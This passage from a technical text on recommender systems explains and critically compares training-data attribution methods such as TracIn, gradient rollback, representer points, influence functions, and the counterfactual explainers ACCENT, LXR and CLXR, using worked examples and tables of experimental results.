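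In a small image network, the step-by-step approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. Checkpoints are a rougher substitute, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on a selection of them may reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily. In their main test, they mislabelled 10% of the training images in a standard dataset and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's list contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions restricted to the last layer. A developer could rank interactions the same way to look for corrupt ones.

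TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows changes over training time, rather than estimating the effect of removing data (*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, 2022). Garima and colleagues consider this approach an advantage when the data contain near copies, since deleting one copy may change nothing even if the copies matter together.

The worked example has two such items, A = (2, 0) and B = (1, 0). Suppose training starts with the user vector at zero and takes steps on the whole loss with learning rate 1/12. The vector's first coordinate, which is also X's score, then reaches its fitted value of 0.5 in one step. A contributes 4/12 = 0.333 and B contributes 2/12 = 0.167. These contributions equal the effects of masking A and B but differ from the effects of refitting.

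If training continues, the first coordinate stays at 0.5, but the credits change. B still has a residual of 0.5, so on every step it raises the score by 1/12 while the penalty lowers it by 1/12. After four steps B's total is 0.417, more than A's 0.333. With a penalty, only the total gradient has to vanish at convergence, and a single interaction's gradient can stay large. This example is therefore an exception to Garima and colleagues' statement that checkpoints after convergence add little because the gradients there are tiny. Recommenders often use such penalties, so the stopping point can change the order of the credits.

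Gradient rollback stores the updates themselves. Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, keep a running total γ(z) for each training example, starting at zero. Whenever training uses z, they add its update:

γ(z) ← γ(z) − η ∇L(z, θ).

After training, they subtract the total from the final parameters θ̂ and compute the score again:

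change in score on removal ≈ ŷ(θ̂ − γ(z)) − ŷ(θ̂).

Unlike TracIn, this method is meant to estimate the effect of removing z and refitting the model, but it ignores how later updates would have differed without z. In the example, rolling back A lowers X's score by 0.333, although a refitted model would use B to recover the full 0.333.

The method suits embedding models because each update touches few vectors. An interaction in plain matrix factorization changes one user vector and one item vector, so γ needs 2h numbers per interaction, where h is the length of an embedding. Lawrence and colleagues work with three-part facts, which need 3h. They describe the overhead as about the size of the model, but it grows with the number of interactions, while the model grows with the number of users and items. On MovieLens 1M with h = 64, the overhead would be 128 million numbers, about 205 times the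 size of the model, though still only about half a gigabyte. Exact totals also require training on one example at a time, which is slow.

Lawrence and colleagues tested gradient rollback on MovieLens 100K, treating each rating as a fact linking a user, a number of stars and a film. For each of 100 test cases, they deleted the one or ten ratings that gradient rollback ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch with the same random seeds. Deleting the top rating lowered the probability of the model's first prediction in 68% of cases, compared with 53% for deleting a random rating that shared a user, a film or a number of stars. When they deleted ten ratings, the figures were 82% and 52%. With a second scoring function, they were 73% and 53% for one rating, and 71% and 61% for ten.

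So the method finds ratings that matter more than random ones, although 68% isn't far above the 50% expected by chance. The MovieLens models also trained for only one pass over the data, so each rating made a single update and the other ratings had little chance to compensate for it.

Lawrence and colleagues prove that the expected error of gradient rollback is below a known limit on how much removing one example can change the model's output. This guarantee is weak, because an estimator that always predicted no change would also meet it. That estimator's error would equal the actual change in output, which is subject to the same limit.

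### Writing the score as a sum over training examples

Representer methods start from the fact that, at the minimum of a penalized loss, the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the training examples. In the worked example, setting the derivative to zero gives

p₁ = 2 × (A's residual) + 1 × (B's residual) = 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

B therefore receives all the credit for X's score, and A receives none. Like Hu and colleagues' split of television scores, this split describes only the fitted score. Refitting the model without B lowers the score by only 0.1, a fifth of the credit B receives.

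The older theorem behind this works for penalties on squared length. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (Tsai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends it to penalties that force a model with very many parameters into a simpler form. Each training example's credit is again its weight multiplied by its similarity to the case being explained, with similarity measured only along the directions the fitted model uses. The weight is −ℓ′/(nλ), where ℓ′ is the derivative of the example's loss with respect to its score, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty.

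For collaborative filtering, they penalize the nuclear norm of the table of predicted scores. This is the sum of the table's singular values, and keeping it small favours tables that a few factors can describe. The fitted table then gives each user u a vector p and each item i a vector v, and the score has two exact expansions:

score(u, i) = Σⱼ α(u, j) (vⱼ · vᵢ), over the items j that u rated

score(u, i) = Σ_w α(w, i) (p_w · pᵤ), over the users w who rated i.

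α is the weight defined above. An interaction matters if the model fits it badly and its item (or user) resembles the one in question. Tsai and colleagues combine both lists into one ranking. Each list already adds up to the full score, so the combined credits add up to twice the score.

Most matrix factorization models don't use this penalty. Tsai and colleagues assume that limiting the length of the vectors has a similar effect, and they drop the constant factor. As a result, the credits have no units and only their relative sizes are meaningful. For example, one user's predicted rating for *Star Trek VI* was 3.89, but the credits include −4.55 for a 3-star rating of *Men in Black* and +3.12 for a 5-star rating of *Star Trek IV*. They also applied the formula to YoutubeNet, which computes user vectors with a deep network. To do this, they froze everything before the final dot product, so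 an interaction gets no credit for helping to train the frozen layers.

They tested the rankings on MovieLens 1M and on 284,867 Amazon ratings of video games, with all ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1. For each of 1,600 test cases, they removed the ratings with the most positive credit, retrained, and measured the change in the predicted score. They then did the same for the ratings with the most negative credit. They removed groups of 10 to 50 ratings on MovieLens and 3 to 15 on Amazon. Each cell gives two average changes, the first for removing positively credited ratings and the second for removing negatively credited ones.

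| Model and data | Representer | TracIn | FIA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, MovieLens | −0.196 / +0.169 | −0.217 / +0.161 | −0.101 / +0.072 | −0.002 / −0.001 |
| YoutubeNet, MovieLens | −0.227 / +0.214 | −0.161 / +0.165 | −0.096 / +0.113 | −0.001 / +0.006 |
| Matrix factorization, Amazon | −0.184 / +0.080 | −0.312 / +0.158 | −0.123 / −0.009 | −0.070 / −0.077 |
| YoutubeNet, Amazon | −0.234 / +0.294 | −0.245 / +0.276 | −0.056 / +0.069 | −0.032 / −0.032 |

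A change of 0.2 corresponds to 0.4 stars. The representer ranking beat FIA in every comparison. This is consistent with FIA's high correlations with retraining, which came from deleting one rating at a time. The groups here were larger, and influence estimates for single deletions can badly understate the effect of a group, as they did for A and B. The representer credits for A and B add up to exactly 0.5, the full effect of removing both.

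TracIn did better than the representer method on ordinary matrix factorization in three of four comparisons, and the fourth was close. For that model, the two formulas have the same form at any one checkpoint, so TracIn is in effect a weighted sum of representer credits over the training run. TracIn is probably the better choice for matrix factorization if the developer has checkpoints. Results on YoutubeNet were mixed, and the representer method was clearly better only on MovieLens.

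The resemblance between these formulas extends beyond these methods. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) prove that any attribution satisfying a short list of conditions must be a weight for the training example times a similarity between that example and the test case. Influence functions fit this form, and TracIn extends it to several similarities, one per checkpoint. In practice, the methods differ in which weight and similarity they use.

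### When a deletion also changes the graph

Graph-based recommenders add a complication because removing an interaction changes the user's scores before any retraining, much as masking would. LightGCN, a widely used graph-based recommender, treats every positive interaction as a link between a user and an item. It mixes the vectors of linked items into the user's vector, and the vectors of linked users into the item's. The link between user u and item i has weight 1/√(NᵤNᵢ), where Nᵤ and Nᵢ are their numbers of links. If a user with four links loses one, the weights of the other three are multiplied by √(4/3), a rise of about 15%.

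The ordinary influence function leaves this out. It removes the deleted interaction's own loss but evaluates all the other losses on the old graph. *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function* adds the missing part:

change in parameters ≈ H⁻¹ (∇L_d + ∇L_s).

L_d is the loss on the deleted interactions. L_s, the spillover term, is the loss on the affected remaining interactions under the old graph minus their loss under the new graph. With one layer of mixing, the affected interactions are those that share a user or an item with a deleted one. Plain matrix factorization has no graph, so L_s is zero, and the full Hessian already covers any indirect effects.

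The method applies this change to the parameters and then scores items on the new graph. It solves one linear system per set of deletions instead of one per score.

The purpose is unlearning, which means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Deleting good data slightly lowers accuracy, but a faulty update could do the same, so the test used bad data, with flipped labels on 2% of the training interactions for matrix factorization and 1% for LightGCN. A successful update should recover as much accuracy as retraining without those interactions. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

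On the Amazon electronics data, LightGCN's AUC was 0.6498 with the flipped labels and 0.6524 after either full retraining or the influence update. Across three versions of AUC, two of them limited to affected users and items, the update recovered an average of 103% of retraining's gain on Amazon and 88% on the BookCrossing book ratings. Without the spillover term, it recovered far less, especially on BookCrossing. For LightGCN, the update took at most 0.6 seconds, while retraining took two to three minutes.

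The comparison without spillover is good evidence that the term matters, but the percentages are ratios of very small differences. Retraining gained only 0.0026 in AUC on Amazon. Matching accuracy is a much weaker result than matching scores, because two models can have the same AUC and still rank a particular user's films differently. The test deleted thousands of interactions together, so it doesn't show how well the method estimates the effect of deleting one.

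Later work has found a similar problem in generative recommenders, which predict an item code by code. An item's probability is the product of the probabilities of its codes, so items that begin with the same code share a factor. Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, show that unlearning one item's interactions can substantially harm recommendations of items with shared codes, even when accuracy on the whole test set is nearly unchanged. Their method trains the model further to forget the deleted interactions and keep the others, with an extra term that controls the total probability of the neighbouring items, and it doesn't use a Hessian. In tests on three Amazon datasets, it kept over 95% of the retrained model's accuracy and took about a thousandth of the time of retraining.

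The methods compare as follows, with h again the length of an embedding.

| Method | Question answered | Saved during training | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and retraining | Effect of removal with refitting, measured directly | Nothing | One training run per deletion, then any score |
| TracIn | How far steps on an example moved a loss or score | One copy of the model per checkpoint | Gradients of the test case and training examples at each checkpoint |
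| Gradient rollback | Effect of removal with refitting, estimated by undoing updates | 2h numbers per interaction | One score for each interaction with the same user or item |
| Representers | How the fitted score splits over training examples | Nothing beyond the final model | One dot product for each interaction with the same user or item, after a one-off decomposition |
| Influence with spillover | Effect of removal with refitting, including the changed graph | Nothing beyond the final model | One linear system per set of deletions, then any score |

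## Why one item outranks another: finding the interactions that decide the order

Only the gaps between scores decide the order, so the interaction that adds most to an item's score may not be the one that puts it first. Suppose a user's top item leads the runner-up by 0.10 and the third item by 0.15. The table shows how far each score would fall if we removed one of three clicks and refitted the model, with negative values for scores that would rise.

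| Click removed | Fall in top item's score | Fall in runner-up's score | Fall in third item's score | Reduction in gap to runner-up | Reduction in gap to third item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Q | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.05 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

P contributes six times as much as R to the top item's score, but removing P leaves the order unchanged. Removing R puts the third item first, because 0.17 is more than 0.15. If the effects are additive, removing the clicks in order of their effect on the top item's score, largest first, would not put another item first until all three were gone.

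### How ACCENT works

*Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, by Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, describes ACCENT, an algorithm they designed to find sets like {R}. ACCENT looks for the smallest set of a user's own interactions that would put a different item first if they were removed and the model refitted. An earlier algorithm, PRINCE, is guaranteed to find the smallest such set for recommenders based on random walks over a graph. That guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, so ACCENT relies on estimates from FIA, the fast approximation to influence functions.

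ACCENT applies these estimates to the score gap between the top item r and a possible replacement c. An interaction's effect is the estimated amount by which removing it would narrow that gap. The search has five steps.

1. Take one candidate c from the model's original top k items. Start with an empty set and the current score gap between r and c.
2. Compute the effect on the gap of every interaction in the user's history, and sort the interactions from the largest effect to the smallest.
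3. Add interactions to the set in that order, subtracting each effect from the gap. Stop when the gap is negative or the next effect is zero or less.
4. If the gap is negative and the set is smaller than any found so far, save the set and c.
5. Repeat for the other candidates, then return the saved set and its replacement.

If the effects added up exactly, step 3 would find the smallest set for each candidate, because the m interactions with the largest effects would close the gap at least as much as any other m. Trying several candidates helps because the runner-up isn't always the easiest item to promote. In the table above, promoting the runner-up requires removing both Q and R, while promoting the third item requires removing only R. Tran and colleagues take candidates from the top k so that the replacement is relevant to the user without being trivially similar to the original item.

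### A reversal that ACCENT misses

In the worked example, X leads Y by 0.09, and removing B would close an estimated 0.083 of that gap. Removing A would close none of it, and removing C would widen it.

ACCENT therefore adds B first, which leaves an estimated gap of 0.007. The next interaction is A, whose effect is zero, so the search stops. Because Y is the only candidate, ACCENT returns no replacement, but refitting the model without B puts Y first.

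The leverage correction raises B's estimate to 0.1, which is enough for ACCENT to find the reversal. Retraining without B would also reveal it. To fix sets that turn out to be too small, Tran and colleagues suggest retraining when ACCENT stops and continuing the search if the order hasn't changed. The same check could correct failed searches, but the algorithm would have to keep the unfinished set {B}, which it currently discards.

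### Testing ACCENT by retraining

Tran and colleagues tested ACCENT on the 452 MovieLens 100K users who had at least ten positive and ten negative ratings. These users had rated an average of 135 films. For each user, ACCENT chose a set of ratings to delete and predicted which film would then replace the top recommendation. The researchers deleted those ratings, retrained the model and checked whether the predicted film came first.

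The experiments used NCF and Relational Collaborative Filtering (RCF), a newer model that combines the items in a user's history using attention weights and recorded relations between items. One baseline consisted of interactions selected only by their influence on the top item's score, as estimated by FIA. A second included only those that also reduced the gap to the second-ranked item. For RCF, two more baselines were built the same way, using attention weights instead of FIA. The results below are for candidates from the top five.

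| Model | Method | Explanations that held | Average interactions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | FIA, top score only | 54.2% | 9.1 |
| NCF | FIA, with gap check | 56.0% | 8.0 |
| NCF | ACCENT | 57.3% | 4.7 |
| RCF | Attention only | 73.0% | 9.4 |
| RCF | Attention, with gap check | 77.0% | 3.6 |
| RCF | FIA, top score only | 80.8% | 4.9 |
| RCF | FIA, with gap check | 81.6% | 4.2 |
| RCF | ACCENT | 81.9% | 2.8 |

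ACCENT's main advantage over FIA is that its explanations are shorter. Its success rate is hardly better, differing from that of FIA with the gap check by six users out of 452 for NCF and one for RCF. Only the differences in explanation length from FIA were statistically significant. Taking candidates from the top 10 or 20 changed ACCENT's success rates by less than one percentage point and made its explanations slightly shorter.

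The attention methods keep the model's parameters fixed when they predict the new top item, so they are a form of masking. Retraining confirmed 77% of the predictions from the version with the gap check. Masking therefore approximated retraining fairly well for RCF, probably because RCF uses the history as an input, so deleting an interaction changes that input as well as the training data.

The RCF figures may not apply to the model as people normally train it. To suit influence functions, Tran and colleagues turned off the random dropout of network units and replaced the activation function with a smoother one. They also paired each liked film with one disliked film during training, instead of the fifty disliked films used for the original model.

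According to one explanation, a user who was recommended *The Devil's Advocate* would have been recommended *My Fair Lady* if they had not rated *Speed*, *Eraser* and *It's a Wonderful Life*. Together, these ratings explain why *The Devil's Advocate* ranked above *My Fair Lady*. A rating can contribute to that lead by lowering the score of *My Fair Lady*, which may be why *It's a Wonderful Life* is included even though it seems a strange reason to recommend *The Devil's Advocate*.

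### Do explanations fail more often for accurate models?

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 100 users from almost the same MovieLens data, and on 10,827 Yelp ratings of popular restaurants by very active users. They used ACCENT and FIA to explain NCF. They also tested a factorization machine, which extends matrix factorization by giving vectors to other features as well as users and items. Influence functions were not a natural fit for this model because they trained it by random sampling instead of gradient descent. Their substitute, DB-FM, deletes an interaction and continues training the trained model without it.

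The table gives the results for candidates from the top five. Error is the recommender's mean squared error, and the average size is calculated only from explanations that held.

| Data | Recommender | Error | Method | Explanations that held | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | NCF | 0.022 | ACCENT | 54% | 9.8 |
| MovieLens | NCF | 0.022 | FIA | 50% | 11.9 |
| MovieLens | Factorization machine | 0.375 | DB-FM | 10% | 1.2 |
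| Yelp | NCF | 0.113 | ACCENT | 27% | 11.7 |
| Yelp | NCF | 0.113 | FIA | 22% | 10.6 |
| Yelp | Factorization machine | 0.375 | DB-FM | 9% | 1.0 |

ACCENT's success rate on MovieLens is close to the original 57%, but its explanations are twice as long. On Yelp, it used more interactions than FIA, so its advantage of shorter explanations is less certain than the first test suggested. With 100 users, the differences in success rate between ACCENT and FIA could easily be due to chance. DB-FM did badly because further training doesn't make a model forget an interaction it has already learned from.

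Liu and colleagues then trained NCF on MovieLens with embedding sizes of 8, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Larger embeddings gave a lower training error. ACCENT's explanations were worse for models with an error below 0.1 than for those above it, so Liu and colleagues concluded that correct predictions are harder to explain than wrong ones.

They suggest two reasons. A poorly trained model may have little confidence in its top item, so removing a few interactions easily displaces it. A well-trained model may also require more accurate influence estimates. Embedding size could matter independently, because larger embeddings allow higher leverage, which makes uncorrected influence estimates less accurate.

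The conclusion about correct predictions goes beyond what the experiment tested. The experiment compared whole models by how well they fitted their training data, not how well they recommend new items, and it didn't separate correct recommendations from wrong ones. The difference between the two datasets is also evidence against the conclusion, because ACCENT succeeded half as often on Yelp, where NCF was less accurate. The Yelp data differ in other ways, so this doesn't refute the pattern, but the evidence for it is weak.

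### Learning which history items to hide

In the masking version of the problem, the recommender stays fixed and the task is to find which history items to hide. Trying every combination is impractical, since a history of 50 items has about 10¹⁵ subsets. In *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Barkan, Bogina and colleagues train a second network to choose the items, a method they call LXR (Learning to eXplain Recommendations).

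The second network, called the explainer, takes a user's history x and a recommended item t. It returns a mask m that rates each history item's importance to the recommendation from 0 to 1. The entry-by-entry product x ⊙ m keeps mainly the important items, while x ⊙ (1 − m) keeps mainly the others. Training encourages a high score for t on the important items, a low score on the others, and a mask with few large entries.

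LXR freezes the recommender's weights but passes gradients through the recommender to the explainer, so it works with any differentiable recommender. LXR needs no examples of good explanations because it learns from the recommender's own scores. *Learning to Explain* (Barkan, Asher and colleagues, 2023) had used a similar design for image classifiers, with up to 25 extra training steps for each image.

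A trained explainer is fast. On MovieLens 1M, Nguyen and colleagues measured about 0.002 seconds per recommended item for LXR, excluding training time, and 0.3 seconds for ACCENT. One weakness is that the explainer learns from fractional histories, in which a film might count as 0.4 of a view. The recommender was trained on whole interactions, and hiding an item completely may have a different effect from reducing its weight.

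### Masks for pairs of items

LXR explains one score, so the items it finds may support a competing recommendation just as strongly. Varasteh and colleagues extend it to the question of why a target item t ranks above a comparison item c. Their simplest version, CLXR-score, runs LXR once for each item and combines the two masks:

m = mₜ ⊙ (1 − m_c).

A history item with importance 0.9 for both t and c scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one with importance 0.6 for t and 0.1 for c scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

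The second version, CLXR-joint, uses the same formula but trains the explainer on pairs. Writing fₜ and f_c for the recommender's scores for the two items, it minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L_cmp = −log(fₜ(x ⊙ m) − f_c(x ⊙ m))

L_pred = −log fₜ(x ⊙ mₜ)

L_inv = log fₜ(x ⊙ (1 − mₜ)) + log fₜ(x ⊙ (1 − m))

L_reg = |m|.

L_cmp favours history items that produce a large score gap by themselves. L_pred favours items that give the target a high score, and L_inv favours a low target score once those items are hidden. L_reg is the sum of the mask's entries, so it keeps the explanation short.

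Whether hiding the chosen items reverses the order depends on the gap that remains afterward, but none of these losses includes that gap. If scores are linear in the history, the omission makes no difference, because the gap from the kept items and the gap from the hidden ones add up to the original gap, so raising one lowers the other. In an autoencoder, the two gaps needn't add up to the original, so a mask could do well on L_cmp without reversing the order.

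A third version, CLXR-tdlr, produces the pair's mask directly and drops L_pred and L_inv. Its comparison loss is

L_cmp = −(fₜ(x ⊙ m) − f_c(x ⊙ m)) / (s₁ − s₁₀ + ε),

where s₁ and s₁₀ are the scores of the first and tenth items for the full history, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by this range keeps the loss on a similar scale for different users.

### How many items it takes to reverse a pair

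Varasteh and colleagues compared each user's top item with a random item from ranks 2 to 10. They hid the 10% of the user's history with the highest mask values, then 20%, and so on up to the whole history, recomputing the scores each time. The minimal perturbation for ranking reversal (MPRR) is the number of history items in the first hidden set that reverses the order of the pair. Coverage is the share of users for whom at least one hidden set reverses the order. Each cell below shows coverage and the average MPRR in items. MF is a version of matrix factorization that computes the user's vector from the history, and VAE is a variational autoencoder.

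| Recommender and data | Most popular first | ACCENT | LXR | CLXR-score | CLXR-joint | CLXR-tdlr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF, MovieLens 1M | 56%, 50 | 68%, 28 | 72%, 33 | 65%, 31 | 80%, 24 | 79%, 26 |
| MF, Yahoo Music | 66%, 15 | 79%, 11 | 78%, 11 | 63%, 10 | 81%, 7 | 80%, 10 |
| MF, Pinterest | 62%, 16 | 58%, 14 | 74%, 11 | 64%, 11 | 77%, 9 | 71%, 9 |
| VAE, MovieLens 1M | 74%, 64 | 77%, 34 | 82%, 30 | 82%, 30 | 92%, 21 | 85%, 27 |
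| VAE, Yahoo Music | 65%, 20 | 67%, 12 | 73%, 14 | 73%, 12 | 83%, 9 | 70%, 14 |
| VAE, Pinterest | 72%, 15 | 86%, 9 | 74%, 15 | 77%, 13 | 78%, 12 | 70%, 13 |

CLXR-joint had the highest coverage in five of the six settings, and no other method used fewer items in any of them. ACCENT had the highest coverage in the sixth, the autoencoder on Pinterest, by eight percentage points. The average MPRR leaves out users whose pair never reversed, so a method that fails on the difficult cases can appear to need fewer items. That is unlikely to explain CLXR-joint's low item counts, because its coverage was usually the highest too.

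The improvement seems to come from training on pairs. With matrix factorization, CLXR-score had lower coverage than ordinary LXR on all three datasets, so combining two masks trained for single items can make an explanation worse. This may be because the formula gives little weight to a history item that is important to both recommendations, even if it raises the target's score much more than the other item's.

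The sets are still long, and even CLXR-joint needed an average of 7 to 24 items, partly because the test hides items in steps of 10%. With a history of 100 films, the test can't show whether hiding fewer than ten would reverse the order, so these sizes can't be compared directly with ACCENT's 2.8 interactions on RCF.

The masking test also uses ACCENT differently from the retraining experiments. It keeps ACCENT's ordering of the history but reruns the frozen recommender to find when the pair reverses. In the worked example, ACCENT ranks B first, and masking B changes the gap from 0.09 to −0.077. The masking test would count this reversal as a success with one item, although ACCENT itself returns no solution for removing items and refitting the model.

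Varasteh and colleagues give an example with an invented MovieLens user and the autoencoder. Hiding *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* moved *Braveheart* above *Alien*. Other science fiction films in the history, including *Apollo 13* and *War of the Worlds*, had much lower mask values, so the explanation is more specific than a general preference for science fiction.

### Explanations made of popular items

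Some pairs may be impossible to reverse. Varasteh and colleagues doubt that any realistic change to a user's history would move Abbas Kiarostami's *A Taste of Cherry* above *Barbie* in a system trained on a general American audience. Popular items are also a problem in an explanation, because a user may find it hard to imagine not having seen *Titanic* or *Star Wars*, even though hiding both may well reverse a pair.

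To measure how much CLXR-joint depended on such items, they trained a version on histories without the most popular 15% of items. On MovieLens, coverage fell from 81% to 56% for matrix factorization and from 93% to 81% for the autoencoder. On Yahoo, it fell much further, from 87% to 24% and from 81% to 26%. When the filtered version found a reversal, it hid a similar share of the history. Coverage may have fallen partly because filtering leaves little of some histories.

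ACCENT has a related problem. *LLM-augmented counterfactual explanations* (Hasami, 2025) studied 736 users of MovieLens 1M and Amazon Video Games who strongly preferred either niche items or blockbusters, and found that ACCENT's explanations were systematically out of line with these preferences. Hasami used a language model to filter out items in a user's history that seemed out of character before ACCENT began its search. The explanations then matched users' tastes better and remained about as short and reliable. But an out-of-character item can be the real reason for a ranking, and ACCENT can't find it once it has been filtered out.

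## Where influence estimates go wrong

FIA and ACCENT rely on assumptions that can all fail for a neural recommender. Both start from a derivative that is exact only at the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, and both assume that the rest of the log would stay the same after a deletion. FIA also assumes that a deletion changes only a few parameters, while ACCENT assumes that the effect of several deletions is the sum of their individual effects.

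### When the loss isn't a bowl

Even a recommender with one user, one item and one number in each vector has a non-convex loss. Let the user's number be p, the item's number q and the target 1, so the loss is (1 − pq)². At p = q = 0.5, the Hessian has 0.5 on the diagonal and −1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 1.5 and −0.5. The negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards as p and q increase by equal amounts.

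The Gauss–Newton matrix, JᵀH_yJ, is a common substitute for the Hessian, where J contains the derivatives of the score with respect to the parameters and H_y is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score. It omits the model's curvature, which is the second derivatives of the score with respect to the parameters. In this example J is (0.5, 0.5) and H_y is 2, so every entry of the matrix is 0.5 and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0. For squared error and other losses that are convex in the score, the Gauss–Newton matrix never has a negative eigenvalue, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

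Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how well influence functions work when the training loss is not convex. They began with a network trained on the Iris flower measurements, small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian. They removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the fitted parameters and compared the actual effects with the estimates. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

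They then tried larger networks on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives rank correlations for the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on the test image that the network fitted worst.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
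| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates generally get worse as networks get deeper. Weight decay improves them on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they were better without it for three of the five networks. Each cell describes one test image, and for the small CNN the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image, so small differences between cells mean little.

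For the small CNN, the estimates agreed well with retraining for the 100 most influential images, but much less well for images near the 30th percentile of influence. This matters particularly for FIA because Cheng and colleagues validated it only on the most influential rating in each case, where influence estimates tend to be most accurate.

On ImageNet, with its 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the retrained models were a poor standard of comparison. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Removing one image in 1.2 million would probably change the loss far less, so the low correlations don't show that the estimates were wrong. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined both the estimates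 and the validation procedures in the fragility experiments, because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

### What the estimates match instead

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae and colleagues argue that influence estimates are fairly accurate approximations of something other than retraining. They divide the gap between an influence estimate and the result of retraining from scratch into five parts.

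| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training from scratch can reach a different minimum from training that starts at the fitted parameters |
| Proximity gap | Damping penalizes movement away from the fitted parameters |
| Non-convergence gap | Retraining continues an unfinished run, so the parameters also move for reasons unrelated to the deletion |
| Linearization error | The estimate follows a straight line where the true response bends |
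| Solver error | The inverse of the Hessian is only approximate |

Bae and colleagues measured each part for networks trained on tables, images and text. The three gaps accounted for most of the difference, while the two errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They use the word "gap" because those three parts come from answering a different question, not from a faulty calculation.

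The quantity that the estimates do approximate is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a deleted example z, it is the set of parameters θ that minimises

Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θₛ)) − L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖².

Here θₛ is the trained parameters, whether or not training had finished, and f is the model's output. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output has moved from the old one. For squared loss, it is the squared difference between the two. The first term keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones rather than to the recorded ratings. The second term removes the influence of z, and the third is the damping.

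The worked example shows why this helps with an unfinished run. X's score is p₁, which reaches 0.5 when training finishes. Suppose training stops at 0.3. If we delete B and train to the end, p₁ rises to 0.4, so deleting an item that supports X seems to help X. In fact the extra training would have added 0.2 with B present and adds 0.1 without it. With no damping, and treating the ridge penalty like another loss, the PBRF minimises

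4(p₁ − 0.3)² + (p₁ − 0.3)² + (p₁ − 0.3)² − (1 − p₁)².

The minimum is at 0.16, a fall of 0.14. The influence estimate is −1.4/12, or about −0.117. Both have the right sign.

Bae and colleagues also compared the estimates with the results of retraining after randomly deleting examples from a tenth of MNIST. The table gives correlations between the estimated change in test loss and three reference values.

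| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from fitted parameters | PBRF | PBRF, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The agreement with the PBRF is strong, but a few large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation, and LeNet's rank correlation is only 0.52. The poor agreement with retraining is harder to interpret. The experiment used 20 deletions per network, and with so few, a correlation must be at least 0.44 away from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. Seven of the ten correlations with retraining fall short of that. Random deletions also tend to have small effects, which noise easily hides. Basu and colleagues studied the most influential examples,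 which probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of results.

Whether the PBRF is good enough depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues show that it can find mislabelled examples, so a developer could use it to look for corrupt interactions. It is less suitable for telling a user what they would have seen without a film in their history, because that depends on a recommender refitted to real ratings. FIA's estimates had correlations of 0.84 to 0.99 with actual retraining. This suggests that the gaps were modest for small recommenders, at least for the largest effects, but the evidence doesn't extend to deep sequence models.

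### Following an unfinished run

Another approach, called unrolling, drops the assumption that training has finished. It follows the effect of a deletion through the steps that training took. If δₜ is the change in the parameters at step t caused by leaving out z, then to first order

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) δₜ + η ∇L(z, θₜ).

Gradient rollback estimates a training example's influence by summing its η ∇L terms, where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the example's loss. Unrolling also includes the factor (I − ηHₜ), where Hₜ is the Hessian of the training loss at step t. Gradient rollback leaves this factor out, so it does not account for how later steps would correct for the missing example.

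In the worked example, the size of B's effect depends on when training stops. A run that starts at zero with learning rate 1/12 reaches p₁ = 0.5 in one step. After that step, the unrolled effect of deleting B is −0.167, exactly the change that a one-step run without B gives. From the second step on, the effect is −0.083, which is the ordinary influence estimate.

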